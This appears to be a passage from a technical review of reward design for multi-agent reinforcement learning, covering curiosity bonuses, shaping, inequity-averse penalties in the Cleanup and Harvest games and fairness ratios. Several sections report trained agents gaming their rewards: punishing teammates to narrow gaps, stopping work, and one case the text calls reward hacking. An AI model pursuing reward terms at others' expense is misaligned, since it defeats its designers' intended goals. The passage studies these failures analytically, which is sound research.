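Longer routes explain almost none of the regret. The seven trained robots travelled only 0.49 further in total than the centrally assigned ones, which adds 0.015 to the regret when all weights are 1. The rest must come from less suitable matches or from unserved tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' explanation that the trained team was fast because it learned to put matching skills ahead of short routes.

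### What an ablation can and cannot show

An ablation can only detect effects on what the researchers measure. Liu and colleagues report time, distance, fairness and regret, but not collisions. If removing the exploration bonus had doubled the number of crashes, the results table would not show it. They also never removed the collision penalty or the completion bonus on its own, so their tests cannot show whether either is needed or is the right size.

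Researchers need repeated training runs to judge small differences between rewards, because two runs with the same reward rarely produce identical policies. If F varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a researcher trains five teams with each reward, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.03. A gap of 0.015, like the one between the full reward and simple distance shaping, could then easily be chance, while a gap of 0.08 probably would not be. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of training runs or the variation between them, so readers can't judge either gap this way.

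Removing one term at a time can also miss the effect of terms that encourage the same behavior. Suppose that while serving a task, a robot incurs 3 in penalties that it could avoid by standing still, and that it receives 4 on arrival and 4 on completion. Either bonus alone makes the task worthwhile, so removing one changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Removing both makes the robot stand still. Testing every combination of five terms takes 2⁵ = 32 versions, or 160 training runs at five runs per version, which is why few studies do it.

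An ablation also compares a term's current weight only with zero. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested three weights for an exploration bonus. Eight agents, four at each end of a narrow corridor, had to reach goals at the opposite end. The task reward depended on each agent's distance to its goal, but agents that simply headed for their goals collided and blocked the entrance, so they had to discover that making way helps. A weight of 0.1 led to useful exploration, while 0.02 and 1 gave worse results. Someone who tested only 0 and 1 could have concluded that exploration bonuses don't help in this task.

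An ablation can't reveal a missing term either. If the designers forgot to penalise blocking a fire exit, every version of the reward would lack that penalty.

### Counts, surprise and noise

The robots' exploration bonus is simple because the designers know what there is to find. In most tasks, designers don't know this and have to reward novelty in general.

One common method bases the bonus on visit counts. If the nth visit to a state earns 1/√n, the bonus shrinks but never reaches zero, and 10,000 visits to the same state earn about 199 in total. Each further visit earns at most 0.01, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted bonus for staying there forever is at most 1. Counting works less well for a whole team's joint position. Ten robots on a grid of 100 cells have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible joint positions, so nearly every one the team reaches is new and the bonus hardly shrinks during training.

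The other common method is to train a model to predict what the agent will observe next and to reward the agent for the model's errors. Familiar places lose their reward as they become predictable, but random events keep theirs because they stay unpredictable. The standard example is a "noisy TV" that keeps showing random pictures, which an agent can keep watching indefinitely. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting such a screen in a maze. The screen slowed learning drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

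An agent's own actions can also cause the noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a test in which the agent had a remote control for the screen. A method that ignores anything the agent can't influence failed this test, because the agent's actions produced the random pictures.

It matters whether more experience would reduce the error. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) calls reducible errors novelty and irreducible ones noise. An early remedy was to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself, so a place gives no more reward once the model has learned all it can there.

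*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares rewarding agents for raw prediction error with rewarding them for reducing that error, on a grid of 900 cells. In 450 cells, the agent can learn to predict what it will observe. The noisy cells show 200 random binary digits on each visit, so even the best possible prediction has an average error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the model's error on the predictable cells was 7.11 for agents rewarded for raw error, about as high as if those cells had been random too. It was 2.94 for agents rewarded for reducing the error.

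Rewarding predictability instead can produce the opposite failure. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of an agent that sits in front of a blank wall because nothing there surprises it. The paper proposes judging information by how much more reward the agent could get by using it. Random pictures contain plenty of information but have zero value, because knowing them doesn't help with the task. Exploring an empty part of a maze has positive value, because the agent can then search elsewhere. By this measure, a bonus for finding tasks is fairly safe, since robots can't serve tasks that nobody has found.

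### Teammates as a source of novelty

Teammates are hard to predict while they are still learning, so a robot rewarded for encountering surprises could end up following another robot around. But filtering out everything unpredictable would lose useful information, because teammates' unexpected behaviour can reveal how the task works, as Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) argue in *Wonder Wins Ways*. In their method, each agent models the others' intentions and uses this model to adjust its own curiosity. The adjustment has little influence early in training, when the model is unreliable. The method did better than existing ones in three sets of test tasks with rare rewards.

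*MIR* (2025) rewards agents for novelty in what their teammates observe. For example, a robot that opens a door for a partner can earn a reward when the partner sees the room behind it, even if the first robot sees nothing new. This improved performance on cooperative tasks with rare rewards.

One agent's exploration can also disrupt the others. Son and colleagues explain that an agent looking for novelty often moves into areas with low task rewards. Its teammates receive less reward too, treat this as a failure and fall back on behaviour that is safe for them individually, so coordination breaks down.

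Their method therefore maximizes exploration while keeping the team's task return at least as high as under the previous policy, rather than adding the bonus to the task reward. For each action, it calculates how much the action improves on the old policy's expected task return and how far the agent's exploration rewards exceed a target, which rises when the team explores more without doing worse. The agent learns from the smaller number. If an action makes the task return 0.3 worse and exceeds the exploration target by 2, training discourages it, whereas a sum with equal weights would give the action +1.7 and encourage it.

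The method was consistently competitive across the test tasks, while the weighted sum's performance depended heavily on its weight. In the corridor, agents learned to make short detours that temporarily lowered the task reward but avoided collisions. The choice of units still has some influence because, when both numbers are positive, doubling the scale of the exploration reward can change which one is smaller.

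### Exploration bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Novelty bonuses based on counts or prediction errors usually don't have the form of potential-based shaping, which changes every policy's return by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that an uncorrected bonus can make seeking novelty more rewarding than finishing the task. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that such bonuses may change the best policy but cites extensive experiments in which they led to better policies. Both can be true, because a slightly wrong reward that agents can learn from may produce better behaviour than a correct one they almost never receive.

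The simplest correction is to shrink the bonus over the course of training. The robots' exploration bonus instead shrinks within each episode and resets to η₀ at the start of the next, so it encourages early discoveries but has as much influence at the end of training as at the beginning. It does little harm, because the number of tasks limits the total bonus and a team that serves every task has to find them all anyway.

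*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) and the later *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* show how to convert any bonus into a potential-based form, including one that depends on more than the current state. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose a program adds the bonus during the episode and subtracts it at the end, scaled up to offset discounting. If an agent receives 0.5 at step 10 of a 50-step episode and γ is 0.99, the program subtracts 0.5/0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.75 at step 50. The discounted sum of the bonus and the deduction is then zero whatever the agent explored, so the best policy stays the same. But the agent may need a long time to learn to expect the deduction, and until then it can still be drawn to the noisy screen.

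Lidayan and colleagues instead base the potential on everything the agent has experienced since training began. In one of their examples, the potential is the number of different states the agent has visited. With 50 visited states and γ = 0.99, reaching a new one earns 0.99 × 51 − 50 = 0.49, and any other move earns 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5. Reaching a new state therefore always earns 0.99 more than any other move. Once the agent has visited every state, the term gives all moves the same reward, so it no longer affects the agent's choices.

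They prove that the final policy can't sacrifice real reward for shaping reward if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. The limit protects against the noisy screen, because without it a potential that counted different pictures would keep rising. The proof treats all of training as one long sequence. If the learning method instead stops counting rewards at the end of each episode, the constant −0.5 gives the agent a reason to end episodes early, as the time penalty did for the wolf.

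### Rewarding each robot's contribution to the search

The definition of a "new" task matters a great deal in the five-part reward. If a task counts as new for each robot that finds it, seven robots can collect 49 bonuses from seven tasks instead of 7. Robots are then still rewarded for visiting places a teammate has already searched, so the whole team can end up searching the same area.

*Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests several bonuses based on what teammates have explored. They helped in many navigation tasks, but no single bonus suited all of them. Treating the team as one large agent and counting how often it had been in each joint position led to thorough exploration but less efficient learning.

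Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, estimate each robot's own contribution. The program keeps a compressed record of what the whole team has observed during the episode. At every step it asks how common the robot's current observation is in that record, given what its teammates observe, and compares this with a counterfactual in which the robot still has its previous observation. It approximates the two likelihoods by counting similar observations, n for the actual one and n′ for the counterfactual, and calculates

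r = ψ(n + 1) − ψ(n′ + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

As written, r is higher when the new observation is more common than the previous one. But the published algorithm reverses the sign, makes the result positive with log(1 + eˣ), and caps it at 5. Moving from an observation with nine similar ones to one with two gives r = −1.33 and a reward of 1.56, while the reverse move earns 0.23. Robots therefore earn more for unusual observations, although Aydeniz and colleagues describe the reward as favouring observations that fit the team's joint behaviour.

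The new reward was tested on teams of simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest. A point counted only if enough rovers observed it at the same time, and the team received its task reward only at the end of the episode. Comparison teams received a reward for varied individual observations. With two points, each needing three to five rovers, the comparison teams did moderately well, but teams with the new reward did better at every level of difficulty. With a single point that needed the entire team of three to six rovers, the comparison teams failed, while teams with the new reward learned to observe it. Maps of the rovers' paths show that the comparison rovers crowded into the same areas without reaching the point together.

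The rover results don't isolate the effect of the counterfactual, because the program also multiplied the exploration reward by the value of a point whenever a rover came within range of it. The reward therefore partly worked as a progress term. A rover that doesn't move has n = n′, so it earns log 2 = 0.69 per step before this multiplication. If the multiplied reward continues for as long as the rover is in range, 40 steps beside a point with a value of 1 give a discounted total of 22.9 at γ = 0.99, far more than the task reward of at most 1 in the single-point version. Waiting at the point is useful there because the rover's teammates have to join it, but in a task where rovers should report a find and move on, the same reward could keep them in place.

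Three further tasks that did not use this multiplier provide better support for the counterfactual. In these tasks, three agents had to catch, avoid or mislead an opponent, and the new reward again outperformed the reward for individual variety.

Combining the two exploration rewards often sped up learning, but the best weight for the individual-variety reward depended on the task. It was 0.5 where that reward alone worked moderately well and 0.1 where it failed. As in the corridor, a weight tuned on one task may not suit another. Aydeniz and colleagues expect their likelihood estimates to become less accurate as teams grow.

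### More terms, better results: a simulated health system

Adding terms doesn't always create a conflict. Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025), in *MAFE*, built simulations of a loan business, a health system and a higher-education system to study fairness over time. The health system has three agents. An insurer sets premiums, a hospital decides who gets a bed first, and a central planner divides a budget between hospitals, public health and insurance subsidies. All three share one reward with three groups of terms:

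- direct rewards, chiefly the insurer's profit
- fairness penalties, based on the standard deviation of rates, such as the share of people insured, across four regions
- rate-based rewards for the population as a whole, such as a higher share of people insured.

Lazri and colleagues trained the agents on direct rewards alone, on direct rewards plus fairness penalties, and on all three groups of terms, weighting every term equally. When they used all three groups, each group improved steadily during training in all three simulations. Leaving groups out often made the results more erratic. When agents in the education system trained only on direct rewards, the rate-based results fell at first and ended roughly where they had started.

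The differences were smallest in the health system. Lazri and colleagues explain that an insurer earns the most when many people have insurance and few fall ill, so pursuing profit also increases much of the rest of the reward.

The rate-based terms may also prevent levelling down. Suppose the share of patients who die is 4% in three regions and 8% in the fourth. The standard deviation is 1.73 percentage points, and it would fall to zero if the share were 10% everywhere, so a fairness penalty alone would favour that change. If the reward also subtracts the average share, the original situation scores −5 − 1.73 = −6.73 and the levelled-down one scores −10. The fairness penalty can therefore be useful alongside the average term, even though it would do harm alone.

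Lazri and colleagues also varied the relative weight of the reward terms and the fairness penalties, and found only a slight trade-off. Rewards fell noticeably only when fairness was weighted far more heavily, and in some cases a fairness penalty raised rewards by steering training away from poor solutions. However, they emphasise "critical trade-offs between fairness, performance, and coordination" in the abstract of the 2026 version.

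This is evidence against assuming that every added term distorts the others, but it comes from measuring the same quantities that the agents were trained to improve, so it doesn't show that they served goals outside the reward. In the health system, the insurer learned to charge close to the maximum premium of $1,000, while the planner spent part of its budget on subsidies that kept insurance affordable. Profit and the share of people insured can both rise this way, and the agents lose only what the planner could otherwise have bought with the subsidy money. In the loan business, the agents learned to approve nearly every applicant, which raises the approval rate, and then reduced repayments to limit defaults. The three groups of terms don't measure whether a health ministry or a bank would want these policies.

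## Inequality penalties in the Cleanup and Harvest games

The agents in the health system shared one reward, so none of them could gain while another lost. In other teams, each agent has its own reward, and what is best for one agent can be bad for the group. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained five such agents to collect apples and added a penalty for inequality to each agent's reward. The penalty was only a means to a large group harvest, and it raised the harvest in two games where selfish learners do badly. In later studies, similar penalties also led agents to attack one another or to stop eating.

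### Two games in which selfish learners fail

Both games take place on a grid, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Each agent sees only the 15 × 15 cells around it.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. Waste builds up in the river, which slows apple growth and eventually stops it. Every episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apple to grow, so an agent has to clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and while one agent is at the river, the others can eat the apples its work produces.

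In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty cell has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are within two cells of it, 2% if there are two, and 0.5% if there is one. An apple takes 20 steps on average to grow back with three others nearby, and 200 with only one. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1 immediately, but the whole group loses every apple the patch would have produced. If the agent leaves the apple, another agent may take it.

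Selfish learners have two difficulties in these games. Their interests conflict, since each agent does best if the others clean or hold back. The harm also comes late, so an agent has to connect an apple it ate with a patch that is empty hundreds of steps later, after four other agents have been eating there too.

The agents can also punish each other with a beam. A hit takes 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from the target's, while a miss takes nothing. No agent gains what the others lose, so each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51. Selfish agents soon stop using the beam. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), selfish populations improved by learning not to punish one another, but they still failed to keep the river clean in Cleanup or preserve the apples in a version of Harvest.

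### The inequality-averse reward

Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to describe people's dislike of inequality. At each step, agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is agent i's ordinary reward from the game, N is the number of agents, e measures each agent's recent rewards, and the sums run over all other agents. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind others, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. After trying a range of values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

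Suppose an agent's recent rewards stand at 2 and those of the other four at 3, 4, 2 and 4. It is behind them by 1, 2, 0 and 2, a total of 5, so it loses 5/4 × 5 = 6.25 on this step, which is more than the reward for six apples. An agent ahead by the same total would lose only 0.05/4 × 5 = 0.0625.

Agents seldom eat on the same step, so comparing the rewards of single steps would say little about who is doing better. The formula therefore compares running totals that fade over time:

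eⱼ(now) = γλ × eⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now).

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) used λ = 0.95 in a later comparison on Cleanup. With γ = 0.99, the fading factor γλ is 0.9405, so an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.54 ten steps later and 0.05 after fifty.

Because of this smoothing, an agent is penalized many times for the same apple. If an agent that is already ahead of everyone eats another apple, its lead grows by 1 and then fades. Although a weight of β = 0.05 seems small, the extra penalties have a discounted total of 0.05/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9405) = 0.73, which leaves the apple worth only 0.27. At any β above 0.069, eating it would be a net loss.

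### Which penalty helped in which game

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately, with these results:

| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| For being ahead | Large gain, but most or all of the group must have the penalty | Small gain when all five have it |
| For being behind | No gain | Large gain, even when only one agent in five has it |

In Cleanup, groups of five agents that were penalized for being ahead learned a solution in which two of them cleaned regularly. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty quickly by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. The penalty for being behind gives it no such reason to clean. An agent can fine those that never clean, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

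In Harvest, fines worked better because agents only have to refrain from taking too many apples. An agent with the penalty for being behind fined others for doing so, and one such agent was enough to keep the apples growing. The penalty for being ahead was a noisy signal, because who is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, and this changes quickly.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that inequality penalties raised group scores from 89 for selfish agents to 275 in Cleanup, and from 485 to 750 in Harvest. It also tested a reward for influencing other agents' actions, with no measure of fairness. The best versions of this method scored 392 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest, but no single version beat the inequality penalties in both games.

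### An early warning of distant harm

Both penalties depend on inequality between agents, not on the waste in the river or the number of apples left. They can still improve the harvest because inequality appears long before the damage does. An agent that overeats gets ahead of the others and is penalized for it within a few steps. The penalty for being behind works indirectly, by giving the other agents a reason to fine the overeater, which then also suffers an immediate loss.

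Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the penalties. The delay removed the benefit of penalizing agents for being ahead in Cleanup and for being behind in Harvest. The agents were still penalized for inequality, so the gains must have depended on when the penalties arrived.

A simple short-term model shows how a penalty for being ahead can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose an agent that cooperates earns 1 and one that doesn't earns 3. If 60% cooperate, the average is 1.8, and an agent that doesn't cooperate is 1.2 above it. A penalty of twice this lead reduces its reward to 0.6, so cooperating is better. If only 40% cooperate, the average is 2.2, the penalty is 1.6, and an agent that doesn't cooperate still gets 1.4, more than the 1 from cooperating. The penalty therefore favors cooperation only when enough agents already cooperate. Hughes and colleagues argue that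 early learning produces enough cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest, where agents first learn to eat everything. The weight of 2 in this example applies once to each agent's short-term reward, so it isn't comparable with a β of 0.05 per step.

Unlike potential-based shaping, the inequality penalty changes which policy is best, so it can also make a harmful policy the best one.

The warning can also be false, because the running totals count only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retrained the agents of Hughes and colleagues with a newer learning algorithm and compared them with a modified version. The modified agents don't see each other's rewards, so each estimates them from what the others do, using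 a model of its own rewards, and then adds what it would expect to earn if it were in the other agent's position.

In Cleanup with five agents, selfish learners collected 248 apples per episode, agents with the original penalty collected 964, and the modified agents collected 1,353. The poorest agent's share rose from 96 apples with the original penalty to 252 with the modified one, and all five agents did some of the cleaning. Without the look-ahead, the modified agents collected about half as many apples.

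These agents could see the whole map. When they could see only a 15 × 15 window, adding the look-ahead to the original penalty cut the harvest from 573 apples to none. Mohamed and colleagues explain that each agent had to judge the others' prospects using parts of the map it had never learned to value from their position, so it reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

### Closing the gap by making others poorer

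The formula gives the same credit whether a gap closes because the poorer agent gains or because the richer agent loses. In the navigation task, robots could even out their distances only by moving more themselves. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with a beam can also narrow a gap by taking rewards away from others.

Hughes and colleagues demonstrated this in a small game with two agents in separate rooms. One agent had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples, but it gained nothing by doing so. Selfish agents did not press the button, but agents with the penalty for being behind did. In a companion game, agents with the penalty for being ahead gave away their own apples, although this could only lower their ordinary reward.

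The earlier example shows how much an agent can gain by fining another. Suppose the agent at 2 has only the penalty for being behind and hits one of the agents at 4, while everyone otherwise earns just enough to keep the running totals steady. Firing takes 1 from its reward, which also puts it further behind the other three, so its reward on that step is −8.5 instead of −6.25. But the target's total drops to −46 and takes 53 steps to overtake the shooter's again. From the seventh step after the shot, the shooter's penalty is lower than it would have been without it. The shooter's discounted gain adds up to about 68, while the group loses 51.

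If the threat of fines stops overeating, the group may still gain overall, as it did in the Harvest tests of Hughes and colleagues. But they call that cooperation "grossly inefficient" because the fines took so much of the reward.

Mohamed and colleagues got much worse results. In a similar game with seven agents, selfish learners had a total reward of 211, while agents with the original penalty averaged −1,935. Only the beam could cause such a loss, which equals about 38 hits per episode. The 95% interval around this average is ±4,576, so the eight training runs must have differed enormously. The modified agents, which had a weaker penalty for being behind, reached 271, but the poorest of them ate almost nothing. With nine agents, the modified agents' total reward also collapsed, to −5,735.

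Agents have another reason to attack when some can earn more than others. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. A hit removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Under a related fairness term, which penalises agents when their rewards are out of proportion to the others', both kinds of agent fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. The low earners had learned to target the high earners because this narrowed the gap in rewards.

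Their remedy is to compare how well each agent is doing within its own range. The program rescales an agent's running total to

(e − lowest e so far)/(highest e so far − lowest e so far).

If each agent is scored by its position within its own range, an agent at 1 in a range from 0 to 2 and an agent at 3 in a range from 0 to 6 both score 0.5, and neither has a reason to attack the other. Combining this measure with separate weights for different kinds of agent and information only from nearby agents removed the difference in time spent out of the game. However, an agent that has never earned much also has a low maximum, so a lasting disadvantage can count as fair under this measure.

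Rewarding punishment directly can be harmful even without a fairness term. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that gives agents extra reward for punishing according to a shared norm. In a game where two agents had to collect coins without taking each other's, both ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins, a case of reward hacking. Under the new method that Tang and colleagues propose, agents punish less often when past punishment hasn't reduced bad behaviour, but the method wasn't tested with inequality penalties.

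Agents can also even out their rewards without harming anyone or doing more of the work. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Cleanup with a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Compared with selfish training, inequality penalties raised a measure of equality from 0.34 to 0.60, but the amount of cleaning hardly changed (0.17 compared with 0.18). In seven of ten runs, only one of the two agents cleaned regularly. The free rider mostly left more apples for its partner instead of helping to clean.

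### Averse agents among selfish ones

Hughes and colleagues call agents with the penalty for being ahead "quite exploitable". They infer this from Cleanup, where the penalty worked only when every agent in the group had it. Such an agent receives no penalty for falling behind, so it has no reason to stop cleaning while a selfish partner eats the apples.

Wei, Demir, Mohamed and their respective colleagues don't test this in their follow-up experiments on inequality penalties, because they give every agent in a group the same kind of penalty. The closest evidence comes from agents with other rewards. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded each agent for the others' average earnings, five agents collected 1,530 apples in Cleanup, more than with any inequality penalty. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest collected no apples. *Social diversity and social preferences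 in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* also found that all-altruist populations had less equal rewards than most others. A few agents can therefore end up with most of the rewards even when none are selfish.

Unequal work also appears without any such training. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested eight language models on extended versions of both games that had hidden rules. The models discovered many of the rules, but fewer and fewer agents cleaned over repeated trials, and every team eventually used up the apples in the Harvest version.

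### When the penalty outweighs the apples

An agent can avoid being ahead of the others by not eating apples. Mohamed and colleagues found that with a strong penalty for being ahead, agents with the original reward stopped eating in Cleanup and harvested nothing in any tuning run. The best weight they found was β = 0.03 for teams of three and seven, below the 0.069 at which an apple becomes a net loss in the earlier example.

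The penalty for being behind can have the same result. In Demir and colleagues' Harvest test, agents that earned 0.5 per apple fell so far behind under the original penalty that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the apples. Unlike the agents in Cleanup, the low earners couldn't have closed the gap by eating as fast as the others.

The benefit also depended on team size. The table gives the number of apples that Mohamed and colleagues' agents collected per episode in Cleanup.

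| Reward | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 373 | 248 | 313 |
| Original inequality penalty | 820 | 964 | 345 |
| Modified penalty with look-ahead | 664 | 1,353 | 1,006 |

With seven agents, the original penalty was hardly better than selfish training. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because an agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but they haven't tested this. Their explanation can't account for the Cleanup result, because they selected a weight of zero for being behind with the seven-agent team, and the formula averages over the other agents instead of summing.

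Even a well-chosen weight can't help much if the selfish outcome is already equal. In Wei and colleagues' two-agent Harvest game, selfish agents scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality. The reward per step fell from 0.49 to 0.43 with inequality penalties, but all the methods used the same random seed, so this difference may be chance. Mohamed and colleagues' selfish agents were also nearly equal in Harvest. They collected about 30 apples each, and the poorest collected 28, because they all ate quickly and left almost nothing to grow back.

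## Fairness as a ratio or a welfare function instead of an added term

An agent that loses reward for inequality can avoid the loss by producing nothing, as agents in Cleanup did when a strong penalty made them stop eating. This can happen because the reward adds output and fairness together, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. Some designers therefore multiply the two or divide one by the other, so that equality is worth little without output.

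### The fair-efficient reward

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed the Fair-Efficient Network, in which agent i receives

r̂ᵢ = (ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

Here uᵢ is the agent's average reward per step so far, ū is the team average of uᵢ, and c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step. The numerator measures how well the team uses its resources. The denominator grows as uᵢ moves away from ū in either direction, so an agent that is ahead loses reward too. The small constant ε, which Jiang and Lu set to 0.1, prevents division by zero.

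Suppose two agents share a machine that earns 1 per step for the one using it. The table shows how four outcomes score under an added penalty, under the ratio, and under the product of the two agents' earnings.

| Average earnings per step | Total minus twice the gap | Ratio (each agent) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0625 |
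| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In the last row the ratio contains 0/0, so the program has to define it. It approaches zero as equal earnings shrink.)

All three scores are highest when the agents share the machine equally and keep it running. But one agent may be too slow to use it for more than a tenth of the time. If the choice is then between the second row and the last, the sum is higher when the machine is left idle, while the ratio and the product are higher when it is used. A penalty weight below 1.25 would also solve the problem here, but a larger gap would need a smaller weight.

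The ratio still favors equality very strongly. It ranks an equally shared machine that is idle half the time above one in full use with a 90–10 split, while the product ranks them the other way round. The constant ε is partly responsible because it acts as a hidden weight. At ε = 0.1, a machine in full use with a 60–40 split scores 1.67, the same as an equally shared machine that runs a third of the time. At ε = 1, the equally shared machine would have to run 83% of the time to match the 60–40 split.

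### What the propositions prove

Jiang and Lu prove that the best set of policies under this reward leaves no resources unused, so no agent can gain without another losing, and that it gives every agent the same amount. The first result holds because, if some of the resource is idle, the agents can divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every uᵢ/ū then stays the same while ū rises, so every agent's reward rises, which means the original policies weren't the best. The second holds because agents with more than the average can give the excess to the others.

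The argument assumes that episodes never end, so agents can split a resource in any proportion by taking turns. It also assumes that any agent can use what another gives up, but the slow agent at the machine can't.

The proof is also limited because its agents change their behaviour together. Suppose each of the two agents uses the machine a quarter of the time and earns a reward of 2.5. If one agent alone takes all the idle time, the averages become 0.75 and 0.25 and its own reward falls to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Taking only a little of the idle time also lowers its reward, because its deviation from the team average grows faster than the average itself. Leaving the machine idle half the time is therefore a Nash equilibrium in terms of long-run averages, much like the case of the two robots that kept sweeping because neither could lift the crate alone. The ratio gives no reward when every agent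 gets nothing, but it can still keep a team at an equal outcome well below the best one.

### A controller that switches between policies

Jiang and Lu found that a single policy struggled to learn both fairness and efficiency, because the same situation can call for different actions depending on how the other agents are doing. They instead gave each agent a controller and four sub-policies. One sub-policy learns from the ordinary task reward. Each of the others earns more for reaching situations where the controller is likely to choose it, which encourages them to behave differently from one another. The controller chooses which sub-policy acts for the next several steps, and only it learns from the fair-efficient reward. Agents can estimate the team average by exchanging numbers with their neighbours.

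In one experiment, four agents moved on a 5 × 5 grid where a single cell gave a reward of 1 per step to the agent standing on it. Each agent saw only the cells next to it, and the controller chose a sub-policy every 25 steps.

| Method | Time the cell was in use | Coefficient of variation | Lowest and highest average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 96% | 1.57 | 0 and 0.88 |
| Inequality penalty | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 and 0.35 |
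| Fair-efficient reward, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 and 0.18 |
| Fair-efficient reward with controller | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 and 0.28 |

The coefficient here uses n − 1, so its maximum for four agents is 2. Selfish agents came close to 2 because one of them usually kept the cell. With the controller, the agents shared the cell fairly evenly, and its use fell by only 6 percentage points. The controller had learned to pick the selfish sub-policy mostly when its agent was behind.

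The single policy also earned much less of the fair-efficient reward itself, so the problem was that training failed to find a better policy, not that the reward was wrong. The difference was clearer in a second game, where ten agents of unequal size and speed collected items and grew larger and faster with each one. They collected 830 items with the controller and 251 with a single policy, although the coefficient of variation was 0.06 in both cases. Agents stuck in an equilibrium like the half-idle machine would produce this result.

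The controller also helped with other rewards. When agents were trained to raise the reward of the worst-off agent, adding the controller increased use of the cell from 47% to 62%. The network's results therefore depend on its structure as well as its ratio reward.

### Tests by rival researchers

Aloor and colleagues tested the earlier Fair-Efficient Network on their navigation task. Its success rate was 10% in teams of three, five, seven and ten, while their own model with the fairness reward reached 95.6–99.8%.

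Aloor and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, tested the network on a task that doesn't suit it. Jiang and Lu's argument applies only when agents can pass a resource back and forth, but in this task a robot that reaches a goal keeps it until the episode ends. Aloor and colleagues also give little detail on how they adapted the network. Their other models all did worse with ten robots than with three, while the network's success rate didn't change, which suggests that it had barely learned to navigate. If so, the result is weak evidence of whether its reward is a good one.

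Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the game in which agents grow. Their own method collected more in total than the network and left the worst-off agent with more. They suggest that the network may achieve its equality through low output. In simulated traffic, where rewards were negative waiting times, the network's training diverged and it produced the longest total waiting time.

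The ratio may have contributed to the traffic result, because it favors inequality when rewards are negative. With an average of −10 and c = 1, perfect equality would score −10/0.1 = −100, while a deviation of 1 would score −10/1.1 = −9.1.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the network in a berry-growing game where some agents move at half speed. The network had the smallest gap between fast and slow agents of all the methods, but its agents ate the berries until few were left and earned far lower rewards than the other methods' agents.

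### Welfare functions

A welfare function takes the returns of all the agents and produces a single score for the whole outcome. Three common ones are:

- max-min, which is the lowest return
- the generalised Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights
- proportional fairness, the sum of logarithms (or, equivalently, the product) that Liu and colleagues used in a weighted form to assign tasks.

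The next table compares the three functions with a plain sum for two agents, using Gini weights of 1 for the lower return and 0.5 for the higher.

| Returns | Sum | Max-min | Gini | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| 7 and 4 | 11 | 4 | 7.5 | 28 |
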